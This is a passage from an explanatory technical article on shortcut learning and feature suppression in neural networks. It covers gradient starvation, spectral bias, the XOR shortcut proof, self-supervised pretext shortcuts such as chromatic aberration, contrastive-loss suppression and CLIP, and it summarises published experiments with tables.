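3. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the weight by the input, which contains the scale again. The feature therefore contributes *ηa²r* times *u* to the output.

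Suppose the intended feature has a scale of 1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time, so its correlation with the label is 0.8. The shortcut has a scale of 5 and agrees 80% of the time, so its correlation is 0.6. Each feature's contribution is proportional to its squared scale times its correlation, which is 25 × 0.6 = 15 for the shortcut and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the intended feature. The shortcut therefore contributes 18.75 times as much, and whenever the two features indicate different labels, the model predicts the one indicated by the shortcut.

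In a linear model, this lead is temporary. The table shows the same model trained with a learning rate of 0.02, assuming that the two features' errors are independent given the label.

| Steps | Contribution of intended feature | Contribution of shortcut | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, shortcut random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.300 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.558 | 80% | 50% |
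| 61 | 0.409 | 0.407 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.525 | 0.350 | 90% | 90% |
| Fully trained | 0.665 | 0.281 | 90% | 90% |

The intended feature overtakes the shortcut at step 61. The scale does not affect the final contributions, because the model can compensate for an input five times larger with a weight five times smaller, but it does affect how long the model takes to reach them. Stopping early or penalising large weights preserves some of the shortcut's advantage. The same is true when the linear model is a probe on a frozen encoder.

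Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks are unbiased towards available features, in the sense that rescaling one feature changes the learned function by no more than a constant factor. This is because, in the limit they study, a linear network can learn only one function up to such a factor. That function still weights each feature by its squared scale, as the first gradient step does, so the proof is consistent with the first row of the table. Their experiments with trained linear models, which showed little bias, correspond to the bottom of the table.

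### Gradient starvation

With the logistic loss, a shortcut can also slow the learning of other features. Each example's influence on the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A cow photograph that gets a probability of 0.99 therefore has one-fiftieth as much influence as one that gets 0.5. If the grass alone brings most cow photographs to 0.99, they contribute very little to learning the cow's shape. Only the exceptions, such as cows on beaches, still have much influence, and there may be few of them.

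*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect, in a setting where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrate it with points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary very close to the points and ignored the vertical direction. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

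"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two are coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. To counter this, it replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident and so keeps the gradients from shrinking to near zero.

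Pezeshki and colleagues tested the output penalty on coloured digits, where a network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, no rule based on the digits could be expected to exceed 75%. The gain is an optimistic estimate, because they used the shifted test to choose their settings, and nobody could do that without knowing the shift in advance.

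The penalised network still used colour. On coloured pictures with no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, so both had learned the misleading colour rule. But the penalised network was much less confident about colour, and when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour. This is good evidence for starvation, because limiting confidence let the network learn a second feature without losing the first.

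### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Theorists often use the *neural tangent kernel* to describe the order in which a network learns features. The kernel's value for two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs for those inputs with respect to its weights. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. For example, if a step on a photograph of a cow in a meadow strongly affects the output for every other photograph of a meadow, the kernel has high values for those pairs.

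In the limit of an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training. The network's output then splits into independent patterns across the inputs, the *eigenfunctions* of the kernel, each with an *eigenvalue* *λ*. With squared error, the remaining error along each pattern shrinks in proportion to *e^(−ηλt)*, where *η* is the learning rate and *t* is training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, a tendency known as *spectral bias*. The linear model in the table has two such patterns, with eigenvalues of about 25.2 and 0.76. The first consists almost entirely of the shortcut, and its error shrinks 33 times as fast as the second's.

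In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) apply this to data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and the much rarer waterbirds on land. They prove that, for a linear network, the directions towards the large clusters have the larger eigenvalues if the cluster centres are about equally far from zero. The network therefore first learns a feature that most training examples share.

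They also derive each direction's weight after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from zero, the final weight for a cluster that holds a fraction *π* of the data is *π/(σ² + π)* in size, where *σ²* is the variance within clusters. For two typical clusters with 45% of the data each and two exceptional ones with 5% each, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05 when the variance is 1, and 0.98 and 0.83 when it is 0.01. The typical clusters therefore dominate the trained model when the examples within each cluster vary a lot, as real photographs do.

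Lim and colleagues show that as the output penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches that of a network trained with squared error, which still favours the larger clusters. This limits what the penalty can achieve, and it means that gradient starvation is not the only reason for a shortcut's influence.

To check the theory on a real network, the researchers measured how well shortcut labels and true labels aligned with the leading eigenvectors of ResNet-18's kernel on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The shortcut labels aligned better. However, the researchers had constructed these labels using the network's own predictions, so the labels were likely to suit the network. A separate test on digits with a patch in the corner avoids this problem. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels increased the alignment of the patch label.

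Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. They prove that if two features are equally predictive, such a network is always biased towards the more available one. The bias first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the theorem shows the direction of the bias but little about its size.

### A proof for the XOR model

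A network whose kernel never changes does not learn new features from the data. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a network that does. Each input consists of *d* values, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a small fraction *λ* of cases, and the remaining values are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent trains both of its layers together on fresh batches of data.

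Neither of the first two values has any correlation with the label on its own, so the one-step calculation above would give both a contribution of zero. The third value has a strong correlation from the start. In the proof, training goes through the following stages:

1. Within a very short time, the sign of each unit's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of the unit's output weight.
2. The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially. The XOR feature also grows, but its head start is smaller by a factor of about the square root of *d*.
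3. Once the network classifies the typical cases confidently, the shortcut's growth slows. By then it is strong enough to suppress the growth of the XOR feature almost completely.

As *d* increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the cases where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn XOR.

The last stage requires the exceptions to become rarer as *d* grows, so that *λ* is much smaller than 1/log *d*. If the fraction of exceptions stays constant, the outcome can be different. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, the XOR feature overtook the shortcut later in training. The network's units then split into one group for XOR and another for the shortcut, and the network never fully unlearned the shortcut.

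LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for the time until this crossing in an idealised network with a single unit. If the XOR feature starts with a strength of 0.01, the formula gives about 13 units of training time when 10% of the cases are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. In this model the intended feature eventually overtakes the easier one, but someone with few exceptions in the data could easily stop training before then.

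### How far the theory reaches

All these proofs rely on conditions that large networks do not meet.

| Result | Main assumptions | Evidence beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues: a strong feature starves a weak one | Constant kernel, two labels, two weakly coupled features | Convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 on faces |
| Hermann and colleagues: ReLU networks favour the available feature | Very wide network with one hidden layer, little variation within each class, approximate kernel | Small networks and ResNet-18 |
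| Lim and colleagues: shortcuts have large eigenvalues and final weights | Linear network, data in round clusters; infinite width for the learning speed only | ResNet-18 and small ReLU networks |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar: the shortcut suppresses XOR | One hidden layer, inputs of +1 and −1, vanishing share of exceptions | Simulations with 10 to 50 hidden units |

The largest network in the table, ResNet-50, has about 25 million parameters, while large language models have many billions. None of the proofs covers transformers, the architecture behind those models, and the only transformer in the experiments above was a small one that Scimeca and colleagues trained on 64 × 64 pixel images. The assumptions also conflict. For example, Hermann and colleagues assume little variation within each class, but in Lim and colleagues' model the size of a cluster hardly matters when the variation is that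 small. These different simplifications still lead to the same conclusion about which feature is learned first, which gives some confidence in that conclusion. They give much less confidence about how strong the bias is in a large model, or whether longer training would remove it.

### Is a preference for simple features a defect?

The same tendency may allow networks to generalise at all. A large network has enough parameters to memorise completely random labels, so a low training loss does not guarantee that it has learned anything useful. Scimeca and colleagues describe a widely discussed explanation of why networks still do well on new data. If someone picks the weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls exponentially as the length of its shortest description grows. Simple functions therefore occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complicated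 ones, and training is more likely to end at one of them. This *simplicity bias* works against memorising, since a list of a million unrelated answers has no short description. Because the argument is about random weights and not trained ones, it makes this outcome plausible but does not prove it.

Pezeshki and colleagues make a similar case for gradient starvation. They conjecture that if the strongest features are reliable in both training and use, a network that never learns the weaker ones has fewer opportunities to overfit.

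This defence is strongest when the simple feature is at least as predictive as its rivals. In the linear example it was less predictive, and until step 61 using it lowered the model's accuracy by ten points, even on the same distribution. Hermann and Lampinen's network likewise relied on a feature that was right 80% of the time when it could have learned one that was right 90% of the time. This kind of bias is a defect by the designers' own measure, and they can detect it without testing on a shifted distribution.

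When the features are equally predictive, as they were for the stars and moons, nothing in the training data makes the simpler one wrong. Pezeshki and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. They argue that learning to follow the arrows does no harm in itself, but that nothing in training then pushes the network to learn chess.

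Which features are simple also depends on the network. A convolutional network can detect colour with very few parameters but needs vastly more to detect orientation, though people can see at a glance which way a triangle points. If the intended feature is the easy one for a given network, the bias helps the designers, so trying to remove it altogether would be a mistake. Reducing it can also lower average accuracy. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to tell blond hair from dark on CelebA, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. In the test, networks trained in the ordinary way classified 40% of blond men correctly and averaged 94.6% over all faces. A tuned version of the output penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified group to 83% but lowered the average to 91.6%.

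## Shortcuts in self-supervised image tasks

Self-supervised training needs no human labels, but a pretext task still has right answers, and a network can find them in ways its designers did not intend. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) ran into this problem in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. Their network received two patches from one photograph and had to predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. A cat's ear is usually above its face, so they expected that a network would have to recognise objects and their parts to do well.

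### Clues to the position of a patch

If two patches touch, the network can match the stripes or grain that continue across their shared border without recognising anything. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide. A long straight line, such as the edge of a table, can still cross the gap, and if the patches always lay on an exact grid, it would enter the next patch at a predictable height. The researchers also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction, which makes such lines harder to match.

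Chromatic aberration was another, unexpected clue. It was discovered when a search for the patches with the most similar representations returned some matches from the same place in another photograph, regardless of what the patches showed. A camera lens bends different colours by different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the image comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. This leaves thin green and magenta fringes along edges, and the fringes vary with the distance and direction from the centre of the picture. A network that detects them can work out where each patch was in the photograph and solve the pretext task by comparing the two locations.

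To check this, the researchers trained a network to predict the coordinates of single patches. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

They tried two remedies. The first, projection, removes the difference between green and magenta from every pixel, so that the green value always equals the average of red and blue. Pure green and half-strength magenta both become the same grey, so the fringes disappear. The second drops two of the three colour channels from each patch at random and replaces them with faint noise. A fringe is a mismatch between channels, so a single channel doesn't show it.

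Projection raised the coordinate network's error to 0.321, still below 0.371. Some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate, since sky tends to be at the top of a photograph. Selecting the best tenth of the results also makes any predictor look more accurate. Both remedies discard colour information that another task might need. For example, an encoder trained only on projected pictures does not learn to use the difference between green and magenta to tell green grapes from purple ones.

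The resulting features were useful for object detection. A detector initialised with the encoder trained with dropped colours reached a mean average precision of 46.3%, compared with 39.8% for the same architecture started from random weights and 54.2% for a detector pretrained on ImageNet labels.

### A network that removes shortcuts

Each new pretext task introduced its own shortcuts. A network trained to predict an image's orientation can use the watermark in the corner, and in other tasks, traces of image resizing or compression revealed the answer. Researchers had to notice each shortcut before they could remove it.

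Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, automated this with a second, smaller network that they call a lens. It takes in a picture and puts out a slightly altered one, which then goes to the encoder. The two networks train together with opposite aims:

1. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the pretext loss on the altered pictures.
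2. The lens adjusts its weights to raise that loss, or to push the prediction towards the answer that the encoder considers least likely.
3. The lens also pays a penalty of *λ* times the squared difference between the original and altered pixels. This stops it from simply blanking out the picture.

The method assumes that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for an adversary to disrupt. Minderer and colleagues tested this by training networks to predict the rotation of small photographs of ten kinds of object. When they added a small arrow that turned with the picture, a linear probe on the resulting encoder identified the objects only 17.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With the lens, the probe reached 76.8%, close to the 81.8% for pictures without an arrow. Artificial colour fringes gave a similar result, 19.3% without the lens and 73.5% with it.

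The gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for encoders trained on ImageNet photographs, with and without the lens. Places205 is a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts.

| Pretext task | ImageNet, no lens | ImageNet, lens | Places205, no lens | Places205, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the rotation | 46.6% | 48.6% | 39.2% | 40.6% |
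| Match altered copies | 43.7% | 46.1% | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| Predict the patch position | 40.2% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Reorder shuffled patches | 37.2% | 40.9% | 39.0% | 40.9% |

The encoders without the lens already had the usual hand-designed remedies, so the lens's gains are in addition to any gains from those remedies. However, the researchers chose whichever of five values of *λ* gave the highest accuracy, which favours the lens a little.

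In the altered pictures for the patch task, the lens changed the colour fringes that chromatic aberration leaves at sharp edges, although nobody had specified this shortcut in advance. For the rotation task it hid text and watermarks, but it also altered the heads and feet of animals. In a picture of dogs, it changed the eyes and noses even when the penalty on changes was at its highest.

The main drawback of automatic removal is that it can remove useful features along with shortcuts. A dog's eyes help classify animals and a watermark doesn't, but the lens can't distinguish the two using the pretext loss. Minderer and colleagues acknowledge that a later task could depend on any shortcut, so they pass each image through the encoder twice, with and without the lens, and join the two representations. The features from altered images alone still improved ImageNet accuracy by about 1 to 3.6 points,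 so the gains don't depend entirely on using both.

The penalty also limits which shortcuts the lens can remove. Shifting the colour of a whole picture changes every pixel and so incurs a large penalty. In the patch task, the lens could not replace the manual step that standardises each patch's colours.

### Contrastive learning and the InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning uses a more general pretext task, matching two randomly altered copies of a photograph, such as two crops. One copy is the *anchor* and the other is its *positive*. The encoder must pick the positive from among the *negatives*, which are copies of other photographs. SimCLR, a widely used method from Google, takes the negatives from the same training batch. CLIP applies the same idea with a caption in place of the second copy.

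The usual loss is InfoNCE. For one anchor with *m* negatives, it is

*loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(sₘ/τ) ) ]*

- *s⁺* is the similarity between the anchor and its positive. It is the cosine of the angle between their representations, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
- *s₁* to *sₘ* are the similarities between the anchor and each negative.
- *τ* is the temperature, a positive number that sets how much differences in similarity matter.
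- The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the positive among all *m* + 1 candidates. The negative logarithm turns it into a loss, as with labelled photographs.

Suppose an anchor has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and similarities of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 to three negatives. With a temperature of 0.5, the four exponentials are about 6.05, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the positive gets a probability of 0.60 and the loss is 0.52. With a temperature of 0.1, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. The closest negative accounts for 67% of the negatives' total exponential at the higher temperature and 99% at the lower one. A low temperature therefore makes training concentrate on the negatives that are hardest to tell from the anchor.

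With a very large number of negatives, the average loss splits into two parts. The first is small when the two copies of each photograph have nearly the same representation, and the second is small when the representations of different photographs are spread evenly in all directions. Neither part specifies which properties of the photographs should determine the directions.

### Feature suppression

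Any property that both copies of a photograph share and that differs between photographs can lower this loss, and the encoder may not need many such properties. Ten yes-or-no properties are enough to pick one photograph out of 1,024 if each one halves the photographs that remain.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three datasets in which they controlled two features, to test how easily one could crowd out the other. In the first, they copied a handwritten digit onto nine places in each ImageNet photograph and varied the number of different digit images they used. With only a few, many photographs carry the same digit, so the digit helps little in finding the positive. As the number grew, linear probes on SimCLR encoders recognised the digits better and the objects in the photographs much worse. Networks trained on the object labels lost little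 accuracy, so the digits hadn't made the objects much harder to recognise.

The second dataset used two handwritten digits on a blank 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table shows how well linear probes classified the fixed-size digit.

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
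| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, accuracy on the small digit fell almost to the level of an untrained network, while accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%. This drop occurs when one object is much easier to detect than another, and the number of objects does not explain it. In a related experiment, SimCLR trained on canvases with eight digits of equal size, and probes still identified single digits with about 99% accuracy.

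In the third dataset, each image had extra channels containing a random binary number. Both copies of the image carried the same number, and the random alterations did not change it. Chen and colleagues could therefore set the exact number of bits of competing information. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the photographs completely. Fifteen bits give 32,768 possible numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 images there is only about a 3% chance that any other image shares the anchor's number, and the number alone is almost enough to find the positive.

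Using other contrastive losses, other batch sizes or a larger store of negatives did not prevent the collapse. In a larger batch, different images are more likely to share the same bits by chance, so other features remain of some use in telling them apart. But each additional bit requires roughly doubling the batch size, and Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

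Real photographs do not come with added random numbers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic. But the random numbers isolate the cause better than the digits do, because they leave the photograph itself unchanged.

### Why contrastive methods distort colour

Colour is one such easy feature in ordinary photographs. Two crops of a beach scene share the same blues and yellows even if they show different objects, and few other photographs have quite the same mixture, so the encoder can match the crops by their colours. To prevent this, contrastive methods randomly change the colours of each crop.

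Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, measured how much this matters by leaving out one alteration at a time. They tested SimCLR, MoCo (which keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches) and inpainting (in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture). The figures are linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet.

| Alterations during training | SimCLR | MoCo | Inpainting |
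|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, flip, blur and colour | 67.9% | 71.1% | 43.7% |
| Without the flip | 67.3% | 70.6% | 43.4% |
| Without the blur | 65.2% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| Without the colour distortion | 45.7% | 60.4% | 43.5% |
| Crop only | 40.3% | 59.0% | 42.7% |

Removing colour distortion lowered SimCLR's score by 22.2 points and inpainting's by only 0.2. If the distortion had helped only by adding variety to the training images, removing it should have lowered inpainting's score as well. An inpainting network has to fill in shapes as well as colours, so it cannot complete its task by recording only the overall colours.

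Minderer and colleagues also applied their lens to SimCLR. It reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, much like the alterations that SimCLR's designers had chosen by hand. Because SimCLR already used those alterations, the lens had little to add on ImageNet. Linear-probe accuracy fell below SimCLR's usual 68.9% at every setting they tried.

The lens helped on other tests, although its ImageNet results alone would have been a reason to discard it. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, SimCLR followed the shape in 29% of its decisions without the lens and in over 40% with it. The average score after fine-tuning on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5 with the lens. Most of that gain came from specialised images and tasks about scene structure, while the score on natural photographs dropped by about one point.

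### Two encoders with the same minimum loss

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that better optimisation need not cure suppression, because an encoder can finish learning and still ignore the objects.

Suppose each picture has several independent features, such as colour, shape and texture, and an encoder turns it into a point on a sphere. The encoder *suppresses* colour if pictures of every colour are distributed over the sphere in exactly the same way. It *distinguishes* colour if pictures of different colours never occupy the same region. Many real encoders would meet neither of these strict conditions. If red and blue pictures partly overlap, for example, a probe could recover some information about colour but not all of it.

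Their first proposition states that, for any feature, one encoder can suppress it and another can distinguish it while both reach the minimum InfoNCE loss. The proof constructs both encoders, assuming that each feature is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, that the random alterations leave every feature unchanged, and that there are infinitely many negatives.

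1. Take an encoder that outputs the value of one feature, say colour, and ignores everything else.
2. Two copies of a picture have the same colour, so their representations coincide. The part of the loss that measures the distance between copies is therefore at its minimum.
3. Colour is spread evenly over the sphere, so the representations are too, and the other part of the loss is also at its minimum.
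4. The encoder is therefore optimal. It distinguishes colour, and it suppresses shape because shape is independent of colour.
5. An encoder that outputs only shape is optimal for the same reasons, and it suppresses colour.

The proposition depends heavily on the assumption that each feature fills the sphere. If a dataset had only ten colours, an encoder that used only colour could produce only ten points, and its loss could still be lowered. The proposition shows that the loss permits complete suppression, but not that training on real pictures leads to it.

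Li and colleagues also give a reason why a longer representation may not help. Appending 900 zeros to each output of the best encoder with 100 output numbers leaves all the similarities unchanged, so the loss stays the same and its gradient stays zero. The padded encoder is therefore at either a local minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss still decreases in some directions. Since the lowest possible loss hardly improves beyond about 200 numbers, moving away from that point would reduce the loss only slightly. The argument doesn't prove that training gets stuck, because training may well escape a saddle point. But in their experiments, doubling SimCLR's output from 512 to 1,024 numbers didn't help it learn a suppressed feature.

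### Lower loss, worse readout

Robinson and colleagues also checked whether a lower loss goes with better features in trained encoders. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, Hermann and Lampinen's collection of coloured, textured shapes, and left out colour distortion because it would spoil the colour feature. They trained another 7 on STL-digits, which has copies of a handwritten digit in a three-by-three grid over a photograph of an object. For each encoder they compared the InfoNCE loss with the errors of linear probes.

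| Dataset | Read more accurately when the loss was lower | Read less accurately when the loss was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Trifeature | Colour | Shape, texture |
| STL-digits | Digit | Object in the photograph |

Choosing the STL-digits encoder with the lowest loss would have been a poor strategy for recognising objects. In the easiest training settings, a probe classified the objects less accurately from the trained network than from the untrained one.

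These correlations compare encoders trained with different settings, not stages of one training run. Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the encoders trained at that temperature over those trained at others. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect the settings rather than how well training minimised the loss. Seven encoders is also a small sample for a correlation. The results are sound evidence that a low loss does not guarantee good features, but weaker evidence that lowering the loss makes features worse.

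Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, found the same order of difficulty in Trifeature. Probes on a SimCLR encoder identified colour 100% of the time, texture 92% and shape 44%. A newer version of MoCo reached 85% on shape, so how severely features are suppressed depends on the method as well as on the data. The two methods differed even more on images that combined a small photograph with a handwritten digit in a separate channel. SimCLR's accuracy on the ten classes of photograph was 10%, no better than guessing, while MoCo's was 77%.

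### Harder negatives

An encoder can tell a red circle from a blue square by colour alone, but it would have to learn something else if all the negatives were red too. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the temperature and choosing more negatives close to the anchor.

On Trifeature, both changes had the same effect. With easy negatives, probes decoded colour well but shape and texture badly. With hard negatives, they decoded shape and texture well, but colour less well. Similarly, with harder negatives on STL-digits, probes decoded objects better and digits worse.

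Robinson and colleagues' second proposition explains why the encoder suppresses colour. Suppose training only compares pictures of the same colour. To minimise the loss, the encoder must spread the red pictures evenly over the whole sphere to tell them apart, and do the same with the blue ones. The two groups then have identical distributions, which is the definition of suppressing colour. Moderately hard negatives only approximate this case, but they push the encoder the same way. Choosing how hard the negatives are therefore means choosing which features to keep, and in ordinary pretraining nobody yet knows which ones later tasks will need.

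### Implicit feature modification

To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues developed *implicit feature modification*, which makes each comparison harder by changing the representations instead of the pictures. It moves the positive's representation a small distance *ε* away from the anchor's direction and moves every negative's the same distance towards it. Of all changes of this size, these raise the loss most. In the formula, they replace the similarity *s⁺* with *s⁺ − ε* and each *sᵢ* with *sᵢ + ε*.

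In the example with three negatives, a temperature of 0.5 and an *ε* of 0.1 lower the probability of the positive from 0.60 to 0.50. To achieve the same loss, the positive's similarity must now exceed each negative's by an extra 0.2. An encoder that already separates the pictures by colour can still lower its loss by also using shape. Training minimises the average of the modified loss and the original one, so it does not push the encoder to stop using colour.

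On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. Gains elsewhere were modest. On STL-digits, it helped slightly with the objects and did not harm performance on the digits. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on *ε*. On lung scans, a linear readout explained 62% of the variation in one measure of breathing capacity, up from 57%, but not all of the other outcomes improved significantly.

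Robinson and colleagues note that the method does not suit pixel-level shortcuts, such as colour fringes, and doesn't reveal which features it has weakened. Zhang and colleagues object that this kind of adversarial training is not guaranteed to preserve features that the encoder has already learned. They instead train several encoders in turn. After each stage they group the pictures by representation, and the next encoder gets negatives only from the anchor's own group, so it cannot reuse the features that formed the groups. Joining the outputs of all the encoders keeps the earlier features, but it makes the representation longer and requires a separate encoder for every stage.

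### Training without negatives, or by reconstruction

All of these remedies still contrast each photograph with negatives, but some methods don't use negatives at all. Joint-embedding methods such as BYOL train two networks to produce matching representations for two copies of a photograph, without comparing them to other photographs. Masked-image methods, such as inpainting, train a network to reconstruct the hidden parts of an image. The two families have performed differently in tests of feature suppression.

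Li and colleagues compared several methods on pictures that each showed a handwritten digit over a photograph of an object. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for the digit and the object.

| Training | Digit | Object in the background |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 47.3% |
| MoCo | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| BYOL | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Contrastive loss plus inpainting | 88.3% | 46.5% |
| Labels for both | 93.0% | 54.5% |

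BYOL failed to learn the digit, as did the contrastive methods, so removing negatives is not enough to prevent suppression. Chen and colleagues also found suppression in BYOL in preliminary tests that added random numbers in extra channels. Training a model to match two copies of an image rewards any feature the copies share, with or without negatives in the loss.

Neither the digit nor the background is inherently easier to detect. The background suppressed the digit in this dataset, but the reverse happened in STL-digits, which combines the same kinds of digit and photograph. STL-digits repeats the digit nine times across the picture, which makes the digit far easier to detect.

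Adding inpainting to the contrastive loss made the digit readable from the representation but lowered performance on the background by about two points. If the representation leaves out the digit, the network restores those pixels wrongly, and the error is large. Chen and colleagues' random numbers likewise had little effect on a variational autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct whole images from a compressed representation.

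A pixel reconstruction loss also rewards the network for encoding details that no later task needs. Inpainting alone reached only 43.7% on ImageNet, far below SimCLR, although removing colour distortion barely affected it. The inpainting network follows a 2016 design, so its low score is weak evidence about later masked-image models. The experiments also don't show whether these later models still suppress features that cover very few pixels and so contribute little to the reconstruction error.

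The combined method also helped on real photographs of faces. A linear probe on SimCLR's representation identified gender in 78.1% of cases and age group in 43.9%, and adding inpainting raised these to 87.2% and 50.0%. Accuracy on ethnicity, which SimCLR already captured fairly well, stayed at about 61%.

Two common evaluations would not have detected most of these improvements. With the usual alterations, the combined method scored 71.0% on ImageNet and MoCo 71.1%. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on labelled digits, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 14.9% to 92.4%, within a percentage point of the combined method's, because SimCLR learned the feature it had not learned in pretraining.

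## Text, people and camera traces in pretrained image encoders

CLIP trains on the same kind of contrastive loss as SimCLR, but it matches photographs to captions instead of matching two altered copies of the same photograph. SimCLR's designers made both copies, so they could distort the colours to remove a shortcut. CLIP's designers collected captions written by other people, so they had much less control over what a photograph and its caption have in common.

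A detail helps with this task if it appears in both the photograph and its caption but in few other pairs in the batch, even if it isn't the main subject. Suppose a batch contains thirty photographs of trucks, and one caption names the firm whose logo is on its truck. Recognising a truck narrows the choice to thirty captions, and reading the logo identifies the right one. Training therefore rewards an encoder for reading text, but not for recording a dent that no caption mentions.

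Bleeker and colleagues argue that this causes a further problem when a photograph has several captions. Each training step uses only one of them. In their example with the boats, a representation that kept only what the caption about the red car mentions would lack the street. Their theorem states that contrastive training produces only such minimal representations, never one that covers all the captions. But they assume that each step makes the encoder discard whatever the current caption leaves out. The InfoNCE loss does not require this, so whether it happens has to be tested by experiment.

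### Numbers added to pictures and captions

Bleeker and colleagues added a number to each photograph and its captions in two collections, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, which have five captions per photograph. They measured the percentage of searches that returned a correct match in the top 1, 5 and 10 results. Adding the three percentages for photograph-to-caption searches and the three for caption-to-photograph searches gives a score out of 600.

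After training on photographs that each had their own number, both models scored a perfect 600 on test pairs that also had numbers. On pairs without numbers, VSE++, the small model trained from scratch, scored almost zero. CLIP, which could already match photographs to captions, scored lower on these pairs than it had before fine-tuning.

Adding numbers to only the photographs or only the captions did little harm. CLIP's score did not fall, and VSE++'s fell slightly when the numbers were in the captions. The collapse happened only when the numbers could be used to match photographs with captions, so clutter can't explain it. The researchers also drew the numbers at random from ranges of different sizes. With larger ranges, a number identified its pair more often, and both models did worse without the numbers.

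They then tried two remedies. The first, *latent target decoding*, adds a second task, in which the model uses its own representation of a caption to predict a separate pretrained text encoder's representation of the same caption. A caption encoder that recorded only the number would fail at this. The second is implicit feature modification, which Robinson and colleagues developed for images. The table gives scores on test pairs without numbers.

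| Model and collection | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and latent target decoding | With numbers and feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

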